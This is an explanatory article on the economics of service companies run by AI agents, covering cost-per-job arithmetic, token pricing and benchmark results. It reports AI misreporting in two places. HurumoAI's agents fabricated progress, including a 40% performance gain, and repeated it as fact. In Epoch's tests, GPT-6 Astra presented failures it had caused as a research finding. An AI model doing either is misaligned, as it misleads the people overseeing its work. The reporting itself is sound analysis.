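# Service companies run by AI agents: costs, prices, early results and accountability

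## What an AI-run company is

An AI-run company is a business in which AI agents, rather than people, make the everyday decisions, including what to offer, what to charge, where to advertise and how to handle complaints. Some are shops or vending machines. Others sell services online, such as translating documents or laying out funeral programmes.

Whether any such company exists yet depends on the definition. The consulting firm BCG wrote in 2025 that a true "AI-only firm", with an AI chief executive and no human employees, did not yet exist. By August of that year, agents were in charge of seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. The agents decided what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to use, according to *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) by Andon Labs, which tests how well AI models run businesses. People still refilled the machines, so this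 example does not contradict BCG's claim.

### How an order gets done

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or a bank account, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, the journalist Evan Ratliff explains the difference with the example of a plane ticket. The user gives the agent a destination, a date and a credit card number and tells it to book the ticket, which it does. Legal scholars use much the same definition, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents operate with only limited or intermittent human oversight.

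The model only produces text. A program reads that text and carries out any command it contains, such as opening a page, sending an email or charging a card. It then returns the result to the model, which writes the next command. This loop runs until the job is finished or somebody stops it.

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs started 15 online businesses that worked this way, for a test it called *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that each had a US bank account, a debit card, a Stripe payment account, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to start sub-agents. One of them traded as Same Day Funeral Programs. An order at such a business might go as follows.

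The agent writes an advertisement and uses the debit card to buy a place for it beside Google's search results. A woman clicks on it and emails to ask whether she can have one page in Spanish. The surrounding program gives the model her email and whatever it has fetched from memory, such as the price list and a note that bilingual orders take longer. This memory is just ordinary files or a database, and the model keeps nothing between sessions unless the program saves it and supplies it again. The agent replies with a price, and the woman sends the text and some photographs.

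The lead agent then starts a sub-agent, which is another run of a model with a narrower instruction, to lay out the pages. It may start a second one to check the names and dates against her email. She pays by card, Stripe keeps its fee and sends the rest to the bank account, and the agent emails her the file. Finally, the agent records the sale, the advertising, the card fee and the inference cost (the bill for running the model) in the accounts. If her grandfather's name is misspelt, the loop starts again at the company's expense.

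Businesses with premises divide the work in a similar way. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent at each of Andon Labs' shops and cafés, with sub-agents for procurement, logistics and messages to customers. The tools for running such businesses are also becoming available ready-made. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced a research preview of Pion, its platform for handing a business over to agents, which includes email, phone, banking and a browser (*A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, Slashdot, 2026). The same month Ant International introduced a business account that agents can use to move money under set permissions (*AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, PYMNTS, 2026). Permissions such as spending limits continue to restrict the agent when no staff are working.

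### Five roles that a founder usually combines

Someone who opens a small translation bureau fills five roles at once. She chooses the business, funds and owns it, directs it, does much of the work, and is legally responsible for it, since her name or her company's name is on the contracts. Agents can take over some of these roles without the others, and most confusion about "companies with no humans" comes from treating them as one.

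An AI agent can direct a business without owning it or doing its physical work. The AI developer Anthropic has published instructions for a shopkeeping agent that begin "You are the owner of a vending machine". They give the agent a starting balance and an email address, and tell it that people at Andon Labs will restock the machine for an hourly fee. The agent directed the business, but people had chosen the trade, put up the money and agreed to do the restocking. Nor could the agent legally be the owner. BCG points out that no jurisdiction recognises an AI as a legal person, so an agent cannot sign a binding document or hold title to a vending machine.

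Choosing the business means picking the product and the plan. A person who says only "make a profit" has set a goal but not chosen a business. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the models generated their own business ideas.

Whoever funds a company usually owns it too, but this need not be so. Andon Labs put $1,000 into each of its 15 test businesses. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers agents that would earn enough to pay for their own operation, and notes that today's agents still depend on computing and tools provided by a human operator. Even an agent that covered its own costs would not become an owner by doing so, because a company that funds itself from sales still belongs to its shareholders.

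Directing is the hardest role to define, because people seldom hand all of it to AI. It includes setting goals, approving spending, checking results and stopping what goes wrong. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) compares a business that runs itself to a self-driving car, in which the passenger names the destination and can step in during an emergency. Owners still set the goals and limits, while agents handle prices, stock, marketing and customers. This leaves some human direction in place, but it would be odd to say that the passenger was driving. The comparison no longer fits when people step in routinely. Fortune (2026) reported one vision of a "fully AI-managed" company in which employees hold the AI accountable for the work instead of doing it themselves. If those employees review its output every morning and send half of it back, they are still running the company.

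Doing the work covers both the customer's job and the physical chores around it. Answering in law covers signing, paying taxes and being the party that a customer can sue. BCG expects human founders to keep the legal role for the foreseeable future, along with defining the company's mission. The difficult cases are those in which the person with the legal role has given up every other role. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who gives a team of agents their first instructions and then exercises no oversight, after which one of the agents finds the business opportunity. How far the founder would be liable for the resulting business is an open question.

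An agent-run company is a business in which agents make the day-to-day decisions, regardless of who owns it or does the physical work. A founderless company is an agent-run company in which an agent also chose the product and plan, though people may still fund and own it. An ownerless company is one that no human owns or controls, directly or through another company. A human-run company is a business that people direct, even if agents do nearly all its work.

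| | Chooses the business | Funds and owns it | Makes day-to-day decisions | Does the work | Answers in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-person company using agents | A person | The same person | The same person | Mostly agents | That person, or their company |
| Agent-run company | A person or an agent | Usually people | Agents | Agents, people or both | Usually the company or the people behind it |
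| Founderless company | An agent | Usually people | Agents | Agents, people or both | Usually the company or the people behind it |
| Ownerless company | A person or an agent | No human | Agents | Agents, people or both | Unsettled |

A company is ownerless only if no person owns or controls it, directly or through another company. A charitable foundation has no shareholders, but its trustees control it, so it is not ownerless. A company without directors is not ownerless either if its shares belong to a second company that people manage, because, as *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues, it is still indirectly linked to human managers. The paper's example of ownership that leads back to nobody, taken from the economist Tyler Cowen, is a program that creates further autonomous programs without any person having directed it to. By contrast, *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an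 "A-corp" that AIs would run but humans would create and ultimately own, so it would be agent-run but never ownerless. The definition does not settle whether the law would let an ownerless company exist.

One-person companies are the kind most often mistaken for agent-run ones. Aaron Sneed, who runs a defence-technology business in Florida, has 15 agents with titles such as chief of staff and head of finance, and says they save 20 hours a week. *Zero Human Companies & AI-Driven Autonomous Businesses* (DeVaul and GLaDOS, 2026), which gives this example, concludes that most of the "zero human" activity in early 2026 was one person doing the work of ten or fifteen. GLaDOS is an AI and the survey is light, so the conclusion is better treated as an impression than a count. A small headcount doesn't show that agents run a company. Swan AI, an Israeli start-up, set out to reach $30 million in yearly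 recurring revenue with three founders, more than twenty agents and no further hires, but it is human-run as long as the founders decide what the agents do.

### Hard cases

HurumoAI appears to be a clear example of an agent-run company. Ratliff started it in June 2025 as an experiment, with himself as chief executive and five agents as colleagues, each with an email address and a phone number. Kyle was co-chief executive, Ash ran technology, Megan ran sales and marketing, Jennifer ran personnel, and Tyler had a junior sales job. Within three months they had a working prototype of Sloth Surf, an app in which an agent browses the web for users who want to procrastinate and emails them a summary. By May 2026 the app had some users but the company had made no money, according to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

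The agents also made things up. Ash gave a detailed report of a 40% gain in mobile performance when no development work had taken place. Whatever an agent invented went into its memory, and the agent repeated it as fact from then on. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, and used up $30 of computing credit before he shut them down. They also mismanaged the one person they supervised, an intern. Megan fired her by voicemail and then messaged her as though she still worked there.

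HurumoAI was a human-run company with an AI staff, although Ratliff told Scientific American that the agents were responsible for running it day to day. Ratliff had decided that the product should be built around AI agents. As Rock-Torcivia reports, the agents generally could not keep a piece of work going without constant prompting, and Ratliff had to keep checking which of their reports were true. Ratliff estimated that about a tenth of what they said was invented. Prompting, checking and stopping the agents are all forms of human direction. The agents probably came closest to running the company themselves during the two hours of offsite planning.

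The answer changes when an agent is in charge and people work on the shop floor. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent named Luna hired two workers, although their legal employer is Andon Labs. Even with human workers, a shop like this is agent-run as long as the agent's decisions are the ones that take effect. If the staff ignored those decisions often enough, they would be running the shop themselves. The difference can be hard to tell from outside. Slashdot reproduces a remark by one clerk there, who said "It's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

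Companies that need a person to open accounts are harder to classify. An agent might design an app, write the code and set the price, but a person has to open the bank account and the app store account because both require a legal identity. Models already differ in how much of this work they pass to people. In Andon Labs' test, Faisal reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would not agree to a website's terms of service for the business it was running, and it asked people for help 21 times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did some of the tasks that the other models handed to a person. If a person only signs, they do a small part of the work and perhaps take on some legal responsibility, but the company is still agent-run. If they read the plan first and refuse to sign when it looks bad, they are approving spending, which counts as directing the company. Both cases look the same on paper, so the company can't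 be classified from its documents alone.

Several firms now sell companies that agents run while the owner only collects the profit. Polsia will launch an online business for $50 a month and run it in return for 20% of the revenue, according to Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*, an interview with Polsia's founder, Ben Cera. According to Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* page, a single prompt will produce a company that an agent runs "with no human intervention". These are sellers' descriptions, and buyers may have more to do. If the descriptions are accurate, the customer's company is agent-run but still has an owner, who does about as much as a typical shareholder. It is also founderless if the prompt leaves the choice of business to the agent, as "earn me some money" does and "Sell watercolour lessons to beginners" does not. Polsia has one founder, no employees and a set of agents, so it may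 well be a human-run company that sells agent-run ones.

### Why services are the case of interest

A fixed cost, such as rent or website upkeep, stays the same however many customers a business serves. Marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more customer, and a business that charges less than this loses money on each sale. The margin is the price minus the marginal cost. Suppose a translation bureau charges $50 for a document, pays a translator $30 to do it, and has fixed costs of $2,000 a month. Its margin is $20 a document, and it breaks even at 100 documents a month.

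Most of the marginal cost in a service business is somebody's time, which an agent might replace. If a model replaces the translator, the company pays for computing instead of the $30, plus whatever it costs to find and redo the bad translations. An agent can replace less of a shop's costs, because the shop still has to pay the wholesaler for every can of soda. BCG expects AI-only firms to appear first where little of the work is physical, as in software development, algorithmic trading and digital marketing, and expects computing, energy and infrastructure to replace wages as their main expense. Bohnsack and de Wet similarly expect Swan AI's costs to consist mostly of computing and AI development.

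Human direction is labour too, and it can be a fixed or a marginal cost. An owner who spends an hour a month setting goals adds a fixed cost, which shrinks per order as orders increase. If someone has to read every translation before it goes out, the reading is a marginal cost, and the total grows with each sale, just as the translator's pay did. HurumoAI's offsite cost $30 in computing credit, but no invoice included the hours Ratliff spent working out which reports were true.

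## What one job costs an agent-run firm

A translation bureau that replaces its translator with an agent still pays for the model, for the drafts that fail and for the advertisement that brought the customer in. Its cost per accepted job is all the spending needed to deliver one piece of work that the customer accepts, including the failed attempts. The cost has four parts:

(k + v)/s + a + qL + F/N

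Producing the work costs (k + v)/s, where k is the cost of inference and paid tools for one attempt, v is the cost of checking the result, and s is the share of attempts that pass the check. If every attempt has the same chance of passing, the company needs 1/s attempts on average, so it pays for two drafts and two checks when half of attempts pass. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses the same idea to find the expected dollar cost of getting a correct answer from a model. It compares that with the cost of a human expert, estimated from typical pay and the time a problem takes.

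The customer acquisition cost, a, is spending on advertising and sales divided by the number of sales won. Some faulty jobs pass the check, so q is the chance that a delivered job is faulty, and L is the loss it causes, such as a refund or compensation. Their product, qL, is the average loss per job, although the company loses nothing on most jobs and all of L on a few. F is the month's fixed cost, and N is the number of jobs that share it.

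*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) has a similar model for an employee who hands tasks to an AI. It adds up the costs of doing, checking and correcting the task, and counts the employer's loss when the result is wrong. Unlike an employee, a company also has to advertise for tasks.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose the bureau spends $4 on the model and $1 on an automatic check for each attempt, and half the attempts pass. It spends $60 to win each customer. One delivered job in fifty is faulty, and each faulty job costs $500. Fixed costs are $5,000 a month, spread over 500 jobs.

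| Part of the cost | Calculation | Per accepted job |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the work | ($4 + $1) / 0.5 | $10 |
| Winning the customer | $60 | $60 |
| Faulty jobs | 0.02 × $500 | $10 |
| Fixed costs | $5,000 / 500 | $10 |
| Total | | $90 |

Inference accounts for $8 of the job's $90 cost (two attempts at $4 each), so the job would still cost $82 if the model were free.

Suppose a human translator takes two hours to do the same job and check her work, at $40 an hour including payroll taxes. Her labour costs $80. If her bureau spends the same on advertising, faults and fixed costs, the job costs $160 in total, so the agent saves $70.

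An established bureau's costs may be lower, though. It might spend $10 to win each customer if most come by recommendation, and a careful translator might let through half as many faults. Her job would then cost $80 + $10 + $5 + $10, or $105. The agent's saving falls to $15, although it still produces a translation for an eighth of her labour cost.

### Which part decides the result

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

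| Change | Producing | Winning the customer | Faults | Fixed costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $60 | $10 | $10 | $90 |
| 90% of attempts pass | $6 | $60 | $10 | $10 | $86 |
| 25% pass | $20 | $60 | $10 | $10 | $100 |
| 10% pass | $50 | $60 | $10 | $10 | $130 |
| $20 to win a customer | $10 | $20 | $10 | $10 | $50 |
| $200 to win a customer | $10 | $200 | $10 | $10 | $230 |
| 5,000 jobs a month | $10 | $60 | $10 | $1 | $81 |
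| 50 jobs a month | $10 | $60 | $10 | $100 | $180 |
| 5 jobs a month | $10 | $60 | $10 | $1,000 | $1,080 |

A much better model, passing 90% of the time, saves about $4 a job. With a much worse one, the agent could fail fifteen times out of sixteen before its work cost as much as the translator's $80. Advertising matters far more than the pass rate. If the agent-run bureau spends $130 on advertising for each customer, it loses its whole advantage over a human-run bureau that spends $60.

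The number of jobs matters most for a new company. With fewer than 63 jobs a month, the agent-run bureau costs more per job than a human-run one with 500. Weak demand raises both the advertising cost per customer and the fixed cost per job. If $3,000 of advertising brings in 5 customers instead of 50, each customer costs $600 instead of $60, and only 5 jobs share the fixed costs. Inference stays at $8 a job, but the total rises to $1,620. A human-run bureau with five customers would have the same problem.

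### When failures are expensive

The low cost of failure in the table holds only if trying again helps and a $1 check can distinguish good work from bad.

Retries often don't help. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, points out that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again (Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*). In an extreme case, half the bureau's 500 orders pass at the first attempt and the other half never pass. The agent gives up on an order after three attempts and refunds the customer. The bureau has then paid for 1,000 attempts, and for the advertising to attract 500 customers, to get 250 accepted jobs. Each accepted job costs $20 to produce, $120 in advertising, $10 in faults and $20 in fixed costs, for a total of $170, compared with $160 for the translator.

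The check also has to catch nearly all faulty work. In the original example, 50 of every 100 attempts pass and one of those 50 is faulty, so the check catches 50 of the 51 faulty attempts. That is a lot to expect of a check that costs a dollar. If it caught only 41, 59 attempts would pass and the cost of producing a job would fall to about $8.50, so a company that tracked only its pass rate would think the agent had improved. But 10 of the 59 would be faulty, which would raise the average loss from faults to about $85 and the full cost of the job to $163.

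One remedy is to stop the agent from grading its own work. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), which measures the cost of solved engineering tasks, records what the model proposed separately from what the software executed, and recalculates the result independently. Instructions in the prompt had not stopped an agent from reading stale answers. This check works for a circuit simulation because there is a result to recalculate, but it is harder to see an equivalent for work such as a eulogy.

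A person has to check any work that software can't judge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that abundant computing drives down the cost of automating a task, while scarce human time and experience limit how cheaply anyone can verify the result. If someone on $40 an hour spends half an hour on each check, v rises from $1 to $20, and an accepted job costs $48. If the pass rate then falls to 25%, the cost rises to $96, and it would be cheaper to have the translator do the job herself.

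### Why token prices are a poor guide

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about three or four characters long, with a higher price for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. In late 2026 a leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version cost $10 and $50. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was listed in July at $1.25 and $4.25, the lowest price for written tokens among the seven models that Rolfes compared. Each hosting company sets its own price for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company with suitable hardware can run them itself and pay for chips and electricity instead.

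These prices alone aren't enough to estimate the cost of a job, because the number of tokens an agent uses per job is unpredictable. At every step, the surrounding program sends the model the whole record of the job so far, including every earlier command, web page and email, so the model processes a longer record each time.

Suppose a job takes 40 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 of which the model wrote. The final record is 80,000 tokens long, but the model reads about 1.64 million tokens over the job. At Fable 5.2's prices, the reading costs $13.12 and the writing costs $0.80. Doubling the job to 80 steps doubles the cost of writing and almost quadruples the cost of reading.

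Providers charge much less to reread text that they have kept in a temporary store, or cache. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for this instead of $8. If the whole record stays in the cache, the 40-step job costs about $1.75 instead of $13.92, before any storage charge. A company that doesn't use the cache could therefore pay about eight times as much as one that does, for the same job with the same model and price list.

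Real agents read even more in proportion to what they write. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) found that the median call to a coding agent at the software company JetBrains sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading would cost twice as much as writing in such a call, even if every token read came from the cache.

It is also hard to predict how many tokens an agent will use on a job. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 software problems each, with four runs per problem. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem, though the most expensive of the four typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Beyond a moderate level of spending, the more expensive runs were not more accurate, and their agents often opened and edited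 the same files repeatedly. Models also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of them solved than on problems that all of them solved, probably because they had no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. Every model underestimated its own token use when asked to predict it in advance, which is a problem for a business that has to quote a price before it starts.

Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, used the most tokens in that test and had the lowest accuracy. The models are now old, so the ranking is out of date, but other models with a low price per token could also take unnecessary steps, use more tokens and be less accurate.

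Rolfes makes a similar case with prices from July 2026. On a task where the model reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000, an attempt costs about 13 cents with Muse Spark and 60 cents with Claude Opus 4.8. Rolfes assumes that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, and that each failure wastes about ten minutes of somebody's time, worth $17. On those assumptions, a completed task costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark.

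This argument is weaker for an agent-run company than for the large businesses Rolfes has in mind. If no employee loses ten minutes to a failure, a failure caught by an automatic check costs only the tokens. Muse Spark then finishes the task for 17 cents, compared with 67 cents for Opus. The better model is worth its higher price when failures reach customers or retries stop working. An agent-run company that doesn't count those losses has a reason to choose the cheaper model and deliver worse work.

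### Paying for an agent with nothing to do

An agent also uses tokens when there are no orders. Suppose it wakes every ten minutes to check for new email and reads a 20,000-token summary of the business each time. It would read 2.88 million tokens a day, which costs about $23 at Fable 5.2's full price for reading, or nearly $700 a month. This adds $1.40 to the cost of each job if the bureau does 500 a month, and almost $140 if it does five. If it does none, the whole amount is a loss. The cost belongs in F, with the rent, even though it appears on the same invoice as the tokens used for translation.

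Waking this agent only when an email arrives would be an easy way to make it cheaper. Stopping an agent from holding meetings, rewriting its plan or researching competitors is harder, as HurumoAI's agents showed with their $30 offsite. Deciding whether to take a job also costs money. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for AI agents, a contractor spends tokens on bidding, choosing a worker, evaluating the result and paying. These steps cost the same whatever the contract is worth, and a contract for a single task does not bring in enough to cover them.

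### What agents cost in practice

Difficult jobs can cost an agent-run firm far more than the $4 in the worked example. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on building software repositories together with proofs that the code is correct. With GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, each completed repository cost $106, including the money spent on repositories it failed to finish. With every other model and setting, the figure was between $182 and $464. The two weakest agents were the cheapest per requirement met, at about 50 cents, because they met many easy requirements but seldom finished a repository. Costs were measured directly for only about a third of the runs, so the exact amounts are uncertain. Still, the cost per completed repository is the more relevant figure for a customer who wants a working product, since a half-finished wedding website is worth less than half the price to them.

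Failed runs in *Vero* also cost more than successful ones for three of the four agents. For GPT-5.5, the median unfinished run cost $53 and the median complete run cost $43. Because the formula assigns every attempt the same cost k, it slightly underestimates the cost of using unreliable agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400 a day and the threshold for the heaviest tenth was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI calculated these amounts at its list prices, so it presumably spends less itself, but an agent-run company that bought the same service at list price would pay the full amount.

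The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. Dividing the median spending by that average gives about $420 per agent workday, or $53 an hour, which is more than the translator earns. The true average cost is probably higher, because the heaviest users pull average spending above the median. The figure shows that an hour of an agent's time isn't always cheap, but it can't be applied to an ordinary service business, because an agent may do far more than a person in an hour and laying out a funeral programme needs less computing than AI research.

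The same OpenAI reports give some idea of a realistic pass rate. In October, agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for watching over training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. At $5 an attempt, including the check, each success would cost $6.30 at the higher rate and $20 at the lower one. The rate on the shorter tasks had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, but better models may not account for all of that increase, since OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated.

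Results on business tasks fall in a similar range. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. The previous version scored 31.4% and 17.9%. A pass rate of one half is therefore a reasonable estimate for a capable agent at the end of 2026, though it may soon be too low.

A company without human direction can count only the tasks its agents complete without help. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. With nobody to intervene, the company would have to try again, refund the customer or deliver whatever it had.

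A large inference bill doesn't mean a business is productive, either. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and compared each engineer's weeks with one another. When an engineer's spending on agents doubled, commits (saved changes to the code) rose by only about 10%. The extra spending was not all waste, because some of it went on research and planning, which produce no commits. But an agent-run company can't assume that doubling its token budget will nearly double the orders it completes.

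### Costs that remain without a payroll

Advertising is the largest cost in the worked example, and replacing staff with agents does not reduce it. An agent can write the advertisement almost for free, but the company still has to bid against human-run competitors for the space.

Payment companies take their fee from the price. If the fee is 3%, the bureau has to charge about $92.80 to cover the job's $90 cost. When it refunds an order, it loses the sale and the money it spent on inference, and it may not get the fee back. Sales tax also comes out of what the customer pays. Tax on profits doesn't belong in the cost of a job, because a company that makes no profit normally owes none.

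Insurance replaces an occasional large loss with a regular bill. The bureau's faulty jobs cost $5,000 a month on average, and an insurer would have to charge more than that to cover its own expenses. If the premium were $6,000 a month, the average of $10 per job for faults would become a fixed monthly cost equal to $12 per job. The bureau might still buy the insurance, since a few bad months at the start could otherwise use up all its money.

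Physical work still needs people or another company. If the bureau pays $12 to have each translation printed and sent by courier, the job costs $102, provided the agent has the translation checked before ordering the printing. If the check comes afterwards, the bureau also pays for printing and delivering the failed drafts. With half of the drafts failing, printing and delivery then cost $24 per accepted job.

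The hours the owner spends directing the agent each month belong in F. Ten hours at $40 an hour add 80 cents to the cost of each job if the bureau does 500 jobs a month. If it does only 50, they add $8 per job, as much as inference does.

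## The argument that agent-run firms will undercut human-run ones

In 2025 BCG asked insurance executives to imagine a new competitor with no employees. In this scenario, the competitor charges premiums 50% lower than theirs, serves customers at any hour and settles claims in minutes, and their company's shares collapse within hours of the news. BCG did not know whether such firms were five years away or fifteen. It expected them to save on benefits, office leases and personnel departments as well as wages. Wages usually rise over time, while BCG estimated that the cost of using AI models was falling about tenfold a year.

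The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a more ambitious case in his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which concerns future AIs that can do basically anything a person can. A company with one excellent AI engineer could make as many copies as it liked, each with the same skill and judgement, for the price of the computing. It could also copy a team that worked well together, or its chief executive, so that the same mind reviewed the code, negotiated the contracts and answered the customers. The copies would pool what they learned. A good human firm cannot reproduce itself this way because its people cannot be copied. Patel was only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

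To get from these pictures to the conclusion that agent-run firms will undercut human-run ones, five premises have to hold:

1. Labour is most of what a service costs.
2. Agents deliver acceptable work for less than people do.
3. Buyers accept the substitute.
4. Human-run rivals cannot match the price by using the same agents.
5. Removing human direction saves more than it loses.

AI agents can threaten human workers just by doing acceptable work cheaply. But this gives agent-run companies an advantage over human-run ones only if human-run companies can't use agents for the same work.

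### How much of the cost is labour

*The Economics of Zero-Employee Firms*, which the Institute for Autonomous Companies wrote for people who want to build such firms, puts labour at 50–70% of total costs for most service businesses. It gives no source, but the range is believable. In the translation bureau described earlier, labour was $80 of a $160 job.

The same article describes the resulting cost advantage as "an order of magnitude or more", which doesn't follow from its own figure. If labour is 70% of a human-run firm's costs and computing is free, an agent-run firm still has to cover the other 30%, so its costs are a little under a third of the human-run firm's. If labour is 50%, they are half. Some overhead, such as rent and recruitment, would disappear with the staff, but a tenfold advantage would also require the firm to eliminate most of its advertising, software, insurance and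 card fees.

BCG's own example, an insurer, is a difficult case for the premise because insurers spend much of their income on claims. Suppose an insurer pays out $65 of every $100 it collects. With no other costs and no profit, it could cut a $100 premium to $65, but at $50 it would lose money on the average customer. To halve its prices, it would also have to pay out less, perhaps by detecting more fraud or insuring only safer customers, and those savings have little to do with wages.

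The premise is much safer for services in which the customer pays mainly for somebody's time, such as bookkeeping, translation or answering support emails.

### Whether the work is good enough

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether agents can do freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI from projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project involves about 11.5 hours of work and is worth $200, according to Scale AI.

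The agent receives the client's brief and files, and has up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Little more than a year after the index came out, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

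One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the original emerald cut. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were crude and rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

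The index also gives a rough idea of cost. The Center for AI Safety set a spending limit of $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget every time, each success would have cost about $950, far more than the median project's value of $200. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each success would cost $363 with the same budget and $121 with a $50 budget. Actual spending was below the limit on most projects, so these are upper estimates for a given budget. They suggest that the cost of using agents has only recently come close to the freelancer's price on a typical project.

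Agents appear more competitive on larger projects. The average project was worth about $600, three times the median, because a few were very large, and the agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. At $363 per success, an agent costs more than a $200 logo is worth but far less than a $3,000 animation, as long as the animation doesn't need a bigger budget.

Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not show that agents could take over a whole profession. Real jobs are often messier, with clients who change their minds, forget to attach files and ask for a discount.

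The research group Epoch AI tried to capture more of this by testing agents on its own employees' work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

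In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, which is a problem when an agent has to check its own company's output.

An agent that scores 82% may save a firm less than 82% of the labour. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that somebody still has to find and fix each mistake, and some mistakes are hard to see. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, which a reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed.

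On the other hand, Epoch had to drop one task from the October round because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. An agent-run firm can choose to sell only the services its agents do well, such as making charts, and decline others, such as work on engagement rings. Agents still fail more often than they succeed when results are averaged over many fields, but the premise already holds for some narrow services, and the number of these is growing quickly.

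Price is also likely to become less of an obstacle. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify for many tasks. But according to Epoch research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of any given level of AI performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. A service that needs today's most expensive model may be able to run on a cheap one in a year or two.

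### Whether buyers accept it

An agent-run firm that does good work cheaply still has to persuade clients to hire it. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman, in *Why clients are still hiring services firms in the AI era*, distinguishes services that clients buy for capacity from those they buy for other reasons. A company that needs 10,000 invoices matched to payments mostly wants the work done, while a company facing a lawsuit wants judgement and somebody who will answer for the advice. Oliver Wyman considers the services most exposed to automation to be contact centres, document review, basic software development and the initial processing of insurance claims.

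The Institute for Autonomous Companies adds that agent-run firms will compete best where customers can measure quality themselves and switch suppliers easily. Such customers don't need to trust the firm much. Someone buying charts, for example, can at least see whether one looks good, and may be able to tell whether it is accurate, before paying for the next.

Insurance is close to the opposite case, because the customer pays now for a promise that may fall due years later. BCG concedes that a new, fully autonomous insurer might struggle to convince people it would honour its policies. It suggests that an established company could guarantee the policies and lend the newcomer its name. That might work, but the guarantor would want a fee, and a prudent one would also want some say in how the insurer was run, which would bring the insurer under human oversight.

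Distrust can be expensive even if most people don't mind dealing with agents. Suppose half of the customers who would have bought from the agent-run translation bureau leave when they learn there is nobody to call. The same advertising then brings in 250 customers a month instead of 500, so the cost of winning each one rises from $60 to $120, and fixed costs per job rise from $10 to $20. The total cost per job rises from $90 to $160, the same as at the human-run bureau.

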